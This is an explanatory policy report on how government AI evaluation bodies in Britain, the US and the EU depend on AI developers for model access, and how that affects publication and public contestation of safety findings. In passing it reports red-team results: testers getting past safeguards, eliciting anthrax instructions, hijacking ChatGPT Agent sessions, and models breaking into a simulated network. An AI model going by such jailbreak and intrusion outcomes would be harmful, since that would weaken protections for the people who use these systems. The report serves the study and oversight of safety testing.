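# How close ties between government AI safety bodies, expert advisers and AI developers affect public debate

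## The bodies, and what co-optation, capture and contestation mean

Since 2023, several governments have set up small technical units that test advanced AI models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Most of these evaluation bodies cannot approve or ban anything. They do much of their work before a model's public release, using access that the developer (the company that trains the model) grants by agreement and can legally withdraw. Governments also take advice from panels of outside experts, which may include developers or their former staff. As a result, a fairly small group of officials, advisers and developers' staff shares knowledge that the public lacks. Defenders of this arrangement say that governments have no other practical way to learn about the technology in time. Critics worry that the group settles safety questions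 in private and that outsiders hear about them too late to object.

### The bodies

The British body came first. It grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. Sunak's government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce that summer and turned it into a permanent AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023 to test models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation AISI. AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it has no separate legal existence to protect it from ministers.

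Vice President Kamala Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute the same week that Sunak launched the British one at the Bletchley Park summit. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk about his months there as an official, Rob Reich (2025) explained that the White House had already persuaded the leading developers to open their newest models to government testers before release, and that the institute was needed to design and run the tests. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal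 agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Below, "CAISI" refers to the body under all three names.

The centre's tasks have changed much less than its name. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as "industry's primary point of contact" in the federal government. It signs voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological weapons, and represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. So the same few officials examine the companies' products and argue the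 companies' case to foreign regulators. The two jobs fit together uncomfortably, but an elected administration assigned both in public, so the centre's closeness to industry is not by itself a sign that something has gone wrong inside it.

CAISI has little basis in law. Reich said that Congress had never authorised or funded the institute, and that the Commerce Department built it from the "couch change" in its budget; Reich cost the government nothing, because Stanford University had lent him. The *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter* (2026), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), states that existing law allows NIST to use up to $10 million a year to establish and run the institute. The two accounts are probably compatible, because permission to spend part of an existing budget is neither new money nor a statute that sets up an agency and fixes its duties.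 A later administration can rename or redirect a body with so little legal basis, or cut its funding.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, took a different approach when it created its AI Office in 2024 to apply the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. For large general-purpose models, the Act lets the Commission demand documents, conduct its own evaluations, order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Those enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Reich used the AI Office as his example of the "traditional coercive force" of law, as opposed to professional norms.

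Governments appoint advisory panels of outside experts or stakeholders to advise them, but keep the decisions for themselves. When AISI was set up, it inherited the taskforce's External Advisory Board, whose members the British government described as "industry heavyweights from national security to computer science". In the United States, President Trump has asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risks, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story. Panels have influence mostly because their members may see a question while officials are still framing it.

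| Body | Founded | Money | Staff | Legal powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | November 2023, from the Frontier AI Taskforce | £360 million in government backing by spring 2026, then a further £120 million in the October 2026 Budget | Over 100 technical staff, by its own count | None |
| CAISI (US) | Announced November 2023; renamed in 2025 and 2026 | $10 million a year | Reich was about the fifth hire, in April 2024; ABC News still called it "tiny" in November 2026 | None; it works by voluntary agreement |
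| EU AI Office | 2024, inside the European Commission | Part of the Commission's own budget | More than 125, by the Commission's count in 2025 | Information requests, evaluations, orders to restrict or withdraw a model; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Advisory panels | By appointment, for a term or a task | Usually the sponsoring department's | Usually a small secretariat | None |

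The British totals cover several years, so they are not directly comparable with the American figure. ABC News put CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, which implies roughly $80 million a year for AISI. That comparison predates the new £120 million that The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October 2026. Britain has far fewer frontier developers than the United States but runs a much larger testing operation, though it still cannot compel anyone to hand over a model.

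### Why the two sides work together

AI evaluators depend on developers for access more than car safety officials depend on carmakers. US officials crash-test cars, publish the data and set national standards, and they can get the cars from a dealer. An AI evaluator that wants to test a model before its public release must ask the company that holds it. Even with access, AISI's researchers receive no information about how developers train the leading models, according to the report in The Indian Express, though in 2023 the British government had talked about giving regulators tools to analyse training data for bias.

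Expertise is also concentrated in AI companies. The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its staff, except senior leaders, up to £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to take the job. Its website lists "senior alumni" of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and "priority access to top models" as reasons to apply. The problem is older than AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026), a law-review article that argues against technology-specific legislation, cites the legal scholar Gary Marchant's point that agencies facing new technologies lack the authority, expertise and money to regulate them fully, and so turn to experts in the regulated industry.

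Computing power is also scarce. Britain promised AISI priority use of a national supercomputer at its founding. Yet *Budget Bytes* (2026), a note by the technology industry's trade association, techUK, records that when the Treasury announced a £165 million biosecurity initiative in October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were to add up to £200 million in model credits and access. The companies' contribution could nominally exceed the state's, though the comparison is rough because the credits are presumably valued at the companies' own prices. It still suggests how much a public programme on AI risk can come to depend on private companies.

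Developers have their own reasons to cooperate. Reich thought the voluntary scheme had been easy to negotiate because it served the companies, which could credibly say they were not grading their own homework and gained some protection against liability if a disaster came. Sunak uses nearly the same phrase to explain why the state must do the testing. Reich worried that the public might mistake the institute for a certification agency. Its staff kept repeating that they ran a narrow set of tests on a few dangers and made no claims about the rest. If the public did make that mistake, companies would benefit even if nobody intended it.

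None of this is sinister, and it can produce knowledge that would not otherwise exist. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026 because it feared what the model could do to computer networks, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it released findings six days after the announcement. But it is hard to tell when useful closeness has turned into something else, and doing so requires more precise definitions of the loose terms used in the debate, such as "too cosy" and "captured".

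### Co-optation

Co-optation, in its standard meaning, is the process by which an organisation absorbs new people or groups into its leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to its stability or existence. The sociologist Philip Selznick gave the term this meaning in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The TVA was a federal corporation that built dams, sold electricity and distributed fertiliser in a poor region of the American South, where many powerful people distrusted it.

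He distinguished two forms by what the organisation shares. In formal co-optation it shares the visible signs of authority, such as seats, titles and administrative chores, but keeps the power. The TVA did this with local farmers' associations, which helped to run its programmes and gave them legitimacy but decided little. In informal co-optation the organisation shares real power with a group strong enough to hurt it. Both have reason to keep this quiet, because admitting it would damage the organisation's claim to serve everyone. The TVA handed its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges and their county agents, who had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, which lobbied for better-off farmers. In return the TVA got local protection, but it ended up working against another federal agency that helped poor tenant farmers, and it gave up part of its policy of keeping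 reservoir shores in public ownership.

In Selznick's main case, the body that absorbed an outside group was changed by it, and the group grew stronger. People who use "co-optation" casually tend to miss this and picture a strong body absorbing its critics. Applied to AI, the term therefore covers two different situations. A government may blunt a critic's opposition by giving them a seat on a panel, or an evaluation body may give a developer a quiet say in its decisions because it fears losing access. In both cases outside opposition weakens, which distinguishes co-optation from consultation and can't be established from a list of board members.

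### Capture

Capture is the more serious charge. Its best-known statement is in the economist George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), which Dickinson quotes: "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Stigler treated regulation as a good with supply and demand. The state can do things no firm can, such as tax, subsidise, or keep rivals out of a market. A favourable rule is worth a great deal to each firm in a small industry, so the firms organise to get it and offer votes and money in return. The same rule costs each member of the public very little, so hardly anyone fights it. As one test, Stigler looked at American states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks and where the railways had less short-distance freight to defend.

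Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, a historian, thought that Stigler's successors had made capture far too easy to diagnose. Their edited volume, *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), defines capture as regulation moving consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, through that industry's intent and action. Anyone alleging capture must therefore state what the public interest was, in terms that others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. They must also produce evidence that the industry sought the change and acted to get it. Showing that the industry liked the result is not enough, because firms and the public sometimes want the same thing.

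Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still does some net good but less than it should. If most capture is weak, repairing the institution is a better remedy than the one Dickinson proposes. Following Stigler, Dickinson treats the risk of capture as a reason to write fewer new laws for AI and to rely on courts and general law.

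Evaluation bodies fit this theory awkwardly, since AISI and CAISI make no binding rules that an industry could acquire. They can supply an official endorsement, and perhaps a reason for legislators to put off something stricter. techUK asked for more AISI money in its Budget submission and counted the £120 million as a win, and OpenAI urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. These requests show almost nothing by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because an accuser would still have to show that the public lost something, and ARI's coalition also asked Congress for testing money on grounds of public safety. The requests look damning on a loose reading of Stigler, under which it is enough that the industry asked for its own examiner and got it.

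### Contestation

Capture and co-optation describe what happens among insiders, so the effect on public debate needs a separate measure. The political philosopher Philip Pettit supplied one, contestation, in *Republicanism* (1997). Pettit holds that people are free when nobody, including the state, can interfere in their lives at will. Elections secure only part of that freedom, because a government with majority support can still ignore the people a decision hurts. Citizens therefore also need the standing ability to contest particular decisions. Pettit named three preconditions for this: a basis for the challenge, which requires officials to decide for reasons that others can inspect; a voice, meaning a recognised way to object; and a forum that gives the objection a proper hearing.

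Public contestation needs information, a channel and a hearing. For AI testing, information means that outsiders can find out what the testers concluded, what officials did about it and why. A channel might be a consultation, a legislative committee, a freedom-of-information request or a court. A hearing requires someone with the authority to change the decision to consider the objection and answer it. Any one of these can be missing when the others are present. For example, members of Congress had a channel when they asked in August 2026 why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports, but they lacked information.

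Pettit accepted limits on publicity, and he did not think that every objector must win. He held that some complaints get a fairer hearing before a tribunal or an expert body, away from popular uproar. Accepting such limits suits a field where full disclosure can do harm. The New York Times reporter who watched AISI's staff coax a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax agreed not to name the system. Readers still learned that the safeguard had failed, that the name was withheld and why, so they could at least argue about whether the reason was good.

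### One late report, explained four ways

A hypothetical case helps distinguish co-optation, capture and contestation. An evaluation body tests a new model two weeks before launch, and its staff take only an afternoon to get past the safeguards against using the model for cyberattacks. They write a critical report, but it is published four months after the model goes on sale. Outsiders can see when the model and the report came out, but not what happened in between.

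The delay may have been ordinary cooperation. The developer asked for time to repair the flaw, because early publication would have shown attackers how to exploit it. The testers could have refused, as everyone involved knew, but they agreed to an end date, checked the repair, and then published the finding with the reason for the delay.

The delay could also be a result of co-optation. Suppose the body feared losing access to the developer's next model, so it quietly let the developer's head of policy into the meeting that sets publication dates, and those at the meeting postponed the report three times. Selznick called this informal co-optation, in which a body gives someone real power without outsiders knowing. In a formal version, the body might instead have appointed its sharpest academic critic to an advisory panel, where she read the draft under a promise of confidentiality. She would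 have had no vote on the publication date and could no longer have complained about it in public.

The evidence would meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture if critical reports came out months late year after year while friendly ones appeared on launch day, if hospitals and legislators made worse decisions as a result, and if letters showed developers pressing for this timing by threatening to end access. A single late report would not be enough, however bad it looked.

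Under political control, a minister's office orders the body to hold the report until after a trade summit. The developer never asked for the delay, and might have preferred early publication to show that it had fixed the flaw. Calling this industry capture would blame the wrong party. The causes can also combine. If the developer had lobbied the minister for the order, the industry would have got its way through political control, and repeated orders of this kind could amount to capture.

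Whether the public could contest the delay is a separate question from what caused it. If the explanation in the cooperative version had not been published, nobody would have behaved corruptly and the repair would still have been worth waiting for, but no outsider could have objected, because no outsider would have known that there was a report. If the minister had instead put his order in writing, published it, and had to defend it before a parliamentary committee that could make him reverse it, the delay would have been open political control. The public would still have had a better chance of contesting it than of contesting an undisclosed delay made with good intentions.

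## Voluntary access to models and what it costs the evaluator

The testers in the hypothetical case of the late report could have refused the developer's request for more time. A real evaluation body's freedom to refuse depends on how it got the model. A body without legal powers gets access in exchange for keeping the developer's secrets, and it always has a reason to care whether the developer will want to work with it again. Supporters of voluntary testing think these drawbacks are small compared with what the public gains.

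### How an access agreement works

Governments approached the developers first. Before the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the British government secured a commitment from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic to let AISI test their latest models before release, according to *Safety first?* (2024), a critical assessment by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI. The American institute signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Such memoranda record what the parties intend to do and usually create no duty that a court would enforce.

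The main terms appear in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* and in a summary by the American National Standards Institute, *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024). The government testers get access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The testers and companies also jointly research how to measure a model's abilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. In return, MeriTalk reported, the companies receive feedback on how they could make their models safer.

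That feedback can involve a second government, because the institute that tests a model may share its results with a counterpart abroad. Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet to AISI before launching it in June 2024, and AISI passed its results to the American institute under a memorandum between the two.

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Commerce Department disclosed at the same time that OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted new terms reflecting directives from the Commerce Secretary and President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The new agreements again cover testing before and after release. NIST listed "product improvements" among the things these partnerships support, the trade publication CIO Dive reported. CAISI therefore openly treats helping the companies as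 part of its work.

Once an agreement is in place, the two sides repeat the exchange for every new model, and the developer decides when the model is ready to show and in which version. In the simplest form of access, testers send questions through an API, a programming connection that returns the model's answers while the model stays on the developer's computers. The Ada Lovelace Institute reported that in spring 2024 testers usually got only this form of access, and that they could not examine the training data. The institute also warned of a "bait-and-switch", because a developer can alter a model after the test, and even small changes may undo its safety features.

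By 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were supplying much more. The lawyer Tom Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, summarised what the two companies and AISI had disclosed. OpenAI gave AISI "helpful-only" models, which follow instructions without the usual refusals. These matter because when an ordinary model refuses to help with a biological weapon, a tester cannot tell whether it has the knowledge to do so. OpenAI also let AISI read the reasoning of its safety monitor, a system that checks conversations for danger. Testers received documentation, non-public tools, and live signals showing which attempts had triggered the filters for dangerous requests, so they could adjust the next attempt.

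In return for access, the evaluator mainly gives the developer an early look at its findings. CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate websites for its user. CAISI's testers combined ordinary software attacks with a method of hijacking the agent, and in about half of their attempts they could take over a session and impersonate the user. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic redesigned parts of its filters after both governments' testers broke through them. Readers of the companies' accounts learned of the flaws and the fixes at the same time.

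Evaluators also need to keep some of their test questions secret, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to do well on them, much as a student might memorise a leaked exam. So a secrecy clause in an access agreement may protect the test as well as the company.

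*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI relies on the goodwill of developers. A developer can end the arrangement by not supplying its next model, without withdrawing from the memorandum or accusing anyone of breaching it. The agreement may stay in force on paper.

The full texts of the American memoranda do not appear to be public. The announcements leave open who may read a draft report, whether the developer can delay it or cut passages, and how long the testers must keep quiet. They also do not define a "major new model" or explain what OpenAI and Anthropic conceded in the renegotiation. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told Parliament in September 2026 that the institute had "long-standing arrangements" to test models from the major developers, which leaves the same points open. Commercial secrecy is a good reason to withhold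 details of an unreleased model, but a much weaker one for withholding a rule about who can delay a report. Unless that rule is public, an outsider who sees a late report cannot tell whether the testers had to wait or chose to.

Governments also deal with these companies in ways other than testing. McKeon (2025), in *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*, reported that on the day British ministers renamed AISI, they announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore using its Claude assistant in public services. The partnership gave the government a practical interest in the success of a company whose products it tests. That interest does not necessarily affect AISI's testing, but a harsh report could also disturb the partnership.

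### What evaluators said in 2024

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) provides the best early evidence of how evaluators experience voluntary access. Between January and April 2024, the institute's researchers interviewed 16 experts from AI developers, testing companies, university laboratories and civil society. The interviews covered AI model testing in general, most of which did not involve AISI.

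The researchers found that access often depended on an evaluator's existing relationship with a company, and one interviewee thought this could compromise the evaluator's independence. Another feared that companies would pick the outside tester they expected to give the most favourable results. A third said companies might have editorial control over what testers published. One interviewee suggested giving testers free access but warned against copying OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, a group of outside experts who probe its models, because members had to sign non-disclosure agreements.

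Developers also differed widely in how they treated testers. One interviewee said some companies were open and eager to help, while others refused to get involved because they did not want to appear to be helping with compliance. Another said companies hesitated to document the decisions they made during testing because they feared legal liability. The researchers contrasted this with British public companies, which must be audited every year by a registered firm under a regulator's oversight.

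These interviews are better evidence of what people in the field worried about than of how often those problems occurred. Most of the specific complaints came from one person each, and the remark about editorial control described something companies could do, without naming a company that had done it. The evidence that developers might not keep their promises was stronger. In *Safety first?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute relayed reports that, six months after Bletchley, three of the four major developers had not given AISI the pre-release access it had requested. The institute concluded that AISI needed legal powers.

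Voluntary access then improved. By 2026 AISI had evaluated more than 30 leading models, according to CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy. CEPA also cites a later assessment in which the Ada Lovelace Institute called AISI's work "world-leading". Developers thus gave more access voluntarily than critics of the arrangement expected in 2024. But better access does not settle the worry about independence, and may make it worse, because an evaluator with more access has more to lose if developers withdraw it.

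### A model of the decision to publish

A simple calculation shows how the prospect of losing access could lead an evaluator to keep a critical finding from the public. The calculation and its numbers were invented for this report, and no evaluation body is known to reason this way.

Suppose that an evaluator has a critical finding whose publication would be worth b to the public. Each period of access, say the time between one major model and the next, is worth v. The evaluator values the future a little less than the present, so it multiplies the value of the next period by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, and the value of the period after that by δ². Added up for ever, future access is worth δv/(1−δ). If publishing adds a chance p that the developer will end access for good, the expected loss is p times that sum, and the evaluator publishes only if

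b > p · δv / (1 − δ).

With v = 1 and δ = 0.9, all future access is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. If p is 0.2, the threshold is 1.8, so a finding must be worth almost two periods of access before the evaluator will publish it. If p is 0.02, the threshold falls to 0.18, and the evaluator publishes all but fairly minor findings.

| Discount factor δ | Value of all future access | Threshold when p = 0.2 | Threshold when p = 0.02 |
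|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 3.8 | 0.38 |

An evaluator that cares more about the long run has more reason to stay silent. It may withhold a finding this year so that it can catch something worse in five years, even if nobody involved is corrupt. The developer does not have to threaten anyone, because the evaluator's decision depends on how likely it thinks retaliation is. A search for written threats could therefore find nothing even where the pressure was real.

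How long access would be lost matters as much as how likely the loss is. If the developer would withhold only its next model and then restore access, a p of 0.2 gives a threshold of 0.18, the same threshold as a 0.02 chance of losing access permanently.

Several assumptions in the calculation could easily be wrong. The evaluator is assumed either to publish now or never to publish, but a real evaluator can also wait for a fix, soften the wording or leave out the developer's name. Each of these might preserve much of the public value at far less risk, so delay and vagueness are probably more common than suppression. The calculation also puts b and v on the same scale, and the evaluator is assumed to count the public's benefit in full. An official who cares mostly about the institute's survival would publish only if the finding mattered more to the public.

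The value of access may also depend on publication. If testing helps people mainly because they learn the results, an evaluator that repeatedly withholds them gains less from each period of access and loses less if access ends. Criticism also might not endanger access at all. An evaluator that never criticises anyone is of little use to a developer that wants to show that its models are independently assessed. In that case p could be close to zero, or criticism could even make continued access more likely.

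One unwelcome report would not refute the model, because nobody can observe b directly and a defender could nearly always reply that it must have been large. Comparing many decisions would be a fairer test. If evaluators who published harsh findings kept their access as often as those who published mild ones, and knew this, p would be about zero and the model would explain nothing. The model would also fail if, other things being equal, bodies with a legal right to models published no more unwelcome findings than those relying on goodwill. The European AI Office, which has legal powers to evaluate models, may eventually provide part of that comparison.

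### Autumn 2026: access stops and returns

In June 2026 AISI had unusually good access to new models, but there were already signs that Washington could interrupt it. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* describes how US export controls had temporarily forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. In August the White House began deciding which organisations could have early access to leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CNBC sources cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House called participation voluntary, but those sources disputed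 this.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, and comparable American organisations did get the model. Writing to the MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, de Zoete confirmed that AISI had not received the model. He wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access, and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

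On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until American officials had tested them. The administration wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story. A senior official quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* said that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". Such a policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, unless American testers had already finished with Astra.

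The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had dropped the request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the gap between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It may have been longer, because officials made the request before Politico reported it. Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days by then, and because Narayan did not list all the models, the public could not tell whether AISI had received it yet.

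It is unclear whether the White House also caused the Mythos decision. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the decision to the American request, and Mint says Anthropic appears to have followed that request. ITPro treats the decision and the request as separate setbacks. Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

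None of these accounts attributes the loss of access to anything AISI had published. So the episode is good evidence that AISI depends on decisions made in San Francisco and Washington, but it is not evidence that AISI censors itself to please the people who make them. AISI learned that it could lose access for reasons unrelated to its own behaviour. In the model, such a risk weakens the case for silence, because there is less point in protecting a relationship that a third party may end anyway. If access has a one-in-ten chance of ending each period whatever the evaluator publishes, all future access is worth about 4.3 instead of 9, and with p at 0.2 the threshold drops from 1.8 to about 0.85.

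The way access was restored could have the opposite effect. Narayan lobbied for the reversal, according to the Telegraph, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles for helping to bring ministers and technology executives together. A report that embarrassed an American developer might now also upset an arrangement that a British minister had personally negotiated with the Trump administration. No published evidence shows that AISI has softened anything for this reason, but it now has a second foreign party to keep on good terms with, and its minister has a stake in the result. Narayan acknowledged how weak his position was, saying Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when it relied on someone else's technology.

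CAISI's position is different because its government has considerable leverage over the companies. The Defense Department designated Anthropic a security risk in March 2026, even though the company was cooperating with CAISI, and an analyst quoted by CIO Dive described the May agreements as "political insurance" for companies that want federal contracts. A developer could legally refuse to give CAISI a model, but its other dealings with the government might suffer. CAISI therefore probably has less reason than AISI to worry about offending the companies, though it has more reason to worry about how the White House will react.

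British outsiders learned about this mostly from newspapers. The Indian Express noted that ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. MPs also had some trouble arranging a meeting with the institute. On 7 September, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that his committee had asked for one almost two months earlier and had heard nothing definite until that week, when AISI offered a date on which members would be away. The committee wanted the meeting for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, so the delay had no evident link to the missing models. But it shows that the institute can be slow to answer the MPs who are supposed to question it, and they need to hear about a loss of access quickly.

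The Trump administration had declined to publish its AI security framework, and organisations from both left and right had written to demand its release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Without the text, outsiders could not check whether withholding models from an ally was settled policy.

### The case for close access

Defenders of the present arrangement can point to findings that outsiders could not have produced. In the document that introduced AISI in 2023, the UK government argued that only governments can run national security evaluations, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. A tester can't judge whether a chatbot's advice about a pathogen is dangerous without knowing what would work. Developers seldom have that knowledge, so they need governments' help with the testing, and governments need access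 to the developers' models.

University researchers have less access to commercial models. One academic told the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2024 that it was frustrating to work on openly available models when the results might not apply to commercial ones. Even a researcher who pays for the commercial product cannot switch off its refusals or watch its filters respond, whereas AISI's staff did both with OpenAI's help. The testers with inside access privately reported the vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within a day. A talented outsider might eventually have found them too.

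AISI's early access to Mythos is the strongest example, because outsiders had no way to check Anthropic's claims about the model. In their *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), British ministers warned of a new generation of AI-assisted attacks and cited AISI's own finding that Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber offence. If the government had insisted on keeping its distance from Anthropic, it would have had no findings of its own to give businesses.

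But none of these examples involved a finding the developer is known to have wanted to keep quiet. AISI's result on Mythos was consistent with Anthropic's own alarm about the model, and OpenAI could present the flaws in ChatGPT Agent as a success because it had already fixed them. The accounts of the 2025 work also come from the companies and the institutes, which all gain if readers think it went well. The evidence supports the claim that close access produces valuable knowledge, but we can learn much less from it about what happens to findings a developer would rather suppress, which is what worries the critics.

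Readers could judge an evaluation better if they knew the conditions under which the testers worked. *Audit Cards* (2025), a review of existing evaluation reports, found that most leave out the testers' level and type of access and any conflicts of interest. An evaluator could disclose which version of a model it received, how long it had access, and whether the developer saw the draft, without revealing anything about how the model works.

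## From test result to public report: the British institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many more models than it reports on by name. Hansard records that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in October 2025 that the institute had tested more than 30 models since November 2023. AISI's list of announcements for the same period contains just two pre-release evaluations of named models, both written jointly with the American institute. AISI pooled some of the other results into charts, and developers described some themselves, but outsiders can't tell what happened to the rest.

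### The path of a finding

In February 2024 AISI explained what it tests for and how it chooses models. It does not appear to have published its rules for deciding whether to report a result publicly, so outsiders have to infer the process from finished reports, ministers' answers and companies' accounts.

AISI's own testers first write up the result internally, deciding what counts as a success and which caveats matter, and readers see only the final version. For example, on 1 December 2026 AISI published the result of a test in which two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without human help. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI stated that it had disabled the models' safeguards, that nobody was defending the network, and that a misconfigured router had given the models a better starting position than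 AISI intended. The router error was AISI's own, and few readers would have found it unaided.

AISI usually tells the developer about its findings next. When a member of Parliament asked whether AISI had assessed xAI's Grok before launch, Narayan replied that the institute "actively works with labs to improve safeguards" once it finds vulnerabilities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Grok* (2026). The access arrangements do not specify whether the developer also sees a draft of the report. It may have good reason to comment on the draft, for instance if the testers were mistaken about which version they had. But it could also ask for milder wording, and nobody outside would know whether it had done that or corrected an error.

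AISI may then wait for a repair. In ordinary software security, researchers often announce in advance how long they will wait. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a company 90 days and then publishes whether or not the company has fixed the problem. AISI has no comparable public deadline. A deadline would also be harder to apply to AI safeguards, because a developer can block one way around a filter and leave a dozen others open. AISI had found some way past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. If AISI waited for a complete repair, it would never publish, so someone has to decide when a partial repair is good enough. There is no documentation of who decides this or whether the developer has to agree.

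The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helped to review the design of Zero Energy and issued its own advice to businesses alongside AISI's findings. This coordination was useful because businesses learned about the danger and the precautions together. It is not publicly known whether the NCSC can also remove passages from a report or hold it back. Ministers certainly could, because AISI is part of a government department. When AISI tests jointly with the Americans, the US government presumably has to approve the text too.

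After testing a model, AISI may publish a full report that names it, a chart that hides its name, or nothing. If AISI publishes nothing, the finding may still appear in the developer's system card, the document a company issues with a new model to describe its tests and risks. For example, Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 included a short account of AISI's testing.

System cards are more timely than AISI's own reports because they normally come out on launch day, when customers are deciding whether to use the model. But the developer writes the card and chooses how much of the government's finding to include. It can put a worrying result next to a reassuring account of the fix. AISI could publish a correction if a card misled people, though readers don't know whether its agreements allow this. OpenAI's account of AISI's work on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent has the same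 limitation. The law firm Burges Salmon summarised how AISI's findings led to changes in the products, the enforcement of OpenAI's policies and the training of its filters, but the summary relies on what the participants chose to disclose.

### What AISI has published

The main known outputs are below. Intervals run from a model's release, or from its announcement in the case of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not release to the public.

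| Report | Model | Time from release to report | Did the publisher name the model? | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, first test results | Five publicly available models | Unknown, because AISI hid the names | No; AISI used colours | AISI |
| November 2024, pre-release evaluation | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28 days | Yes | AISI and the American institute |
| December 2024, pre-release evaluation | OpenAI o1 | 13 days | Yes | AISI and the American institute |
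| September 2025, account of safeguard testing | GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent | About five and eight weeks | Yes | OpenAI |
| December 2025, Frontier AI Trends Report | Models tested over two years | Up to two years | Not in the headline findings | AISI |
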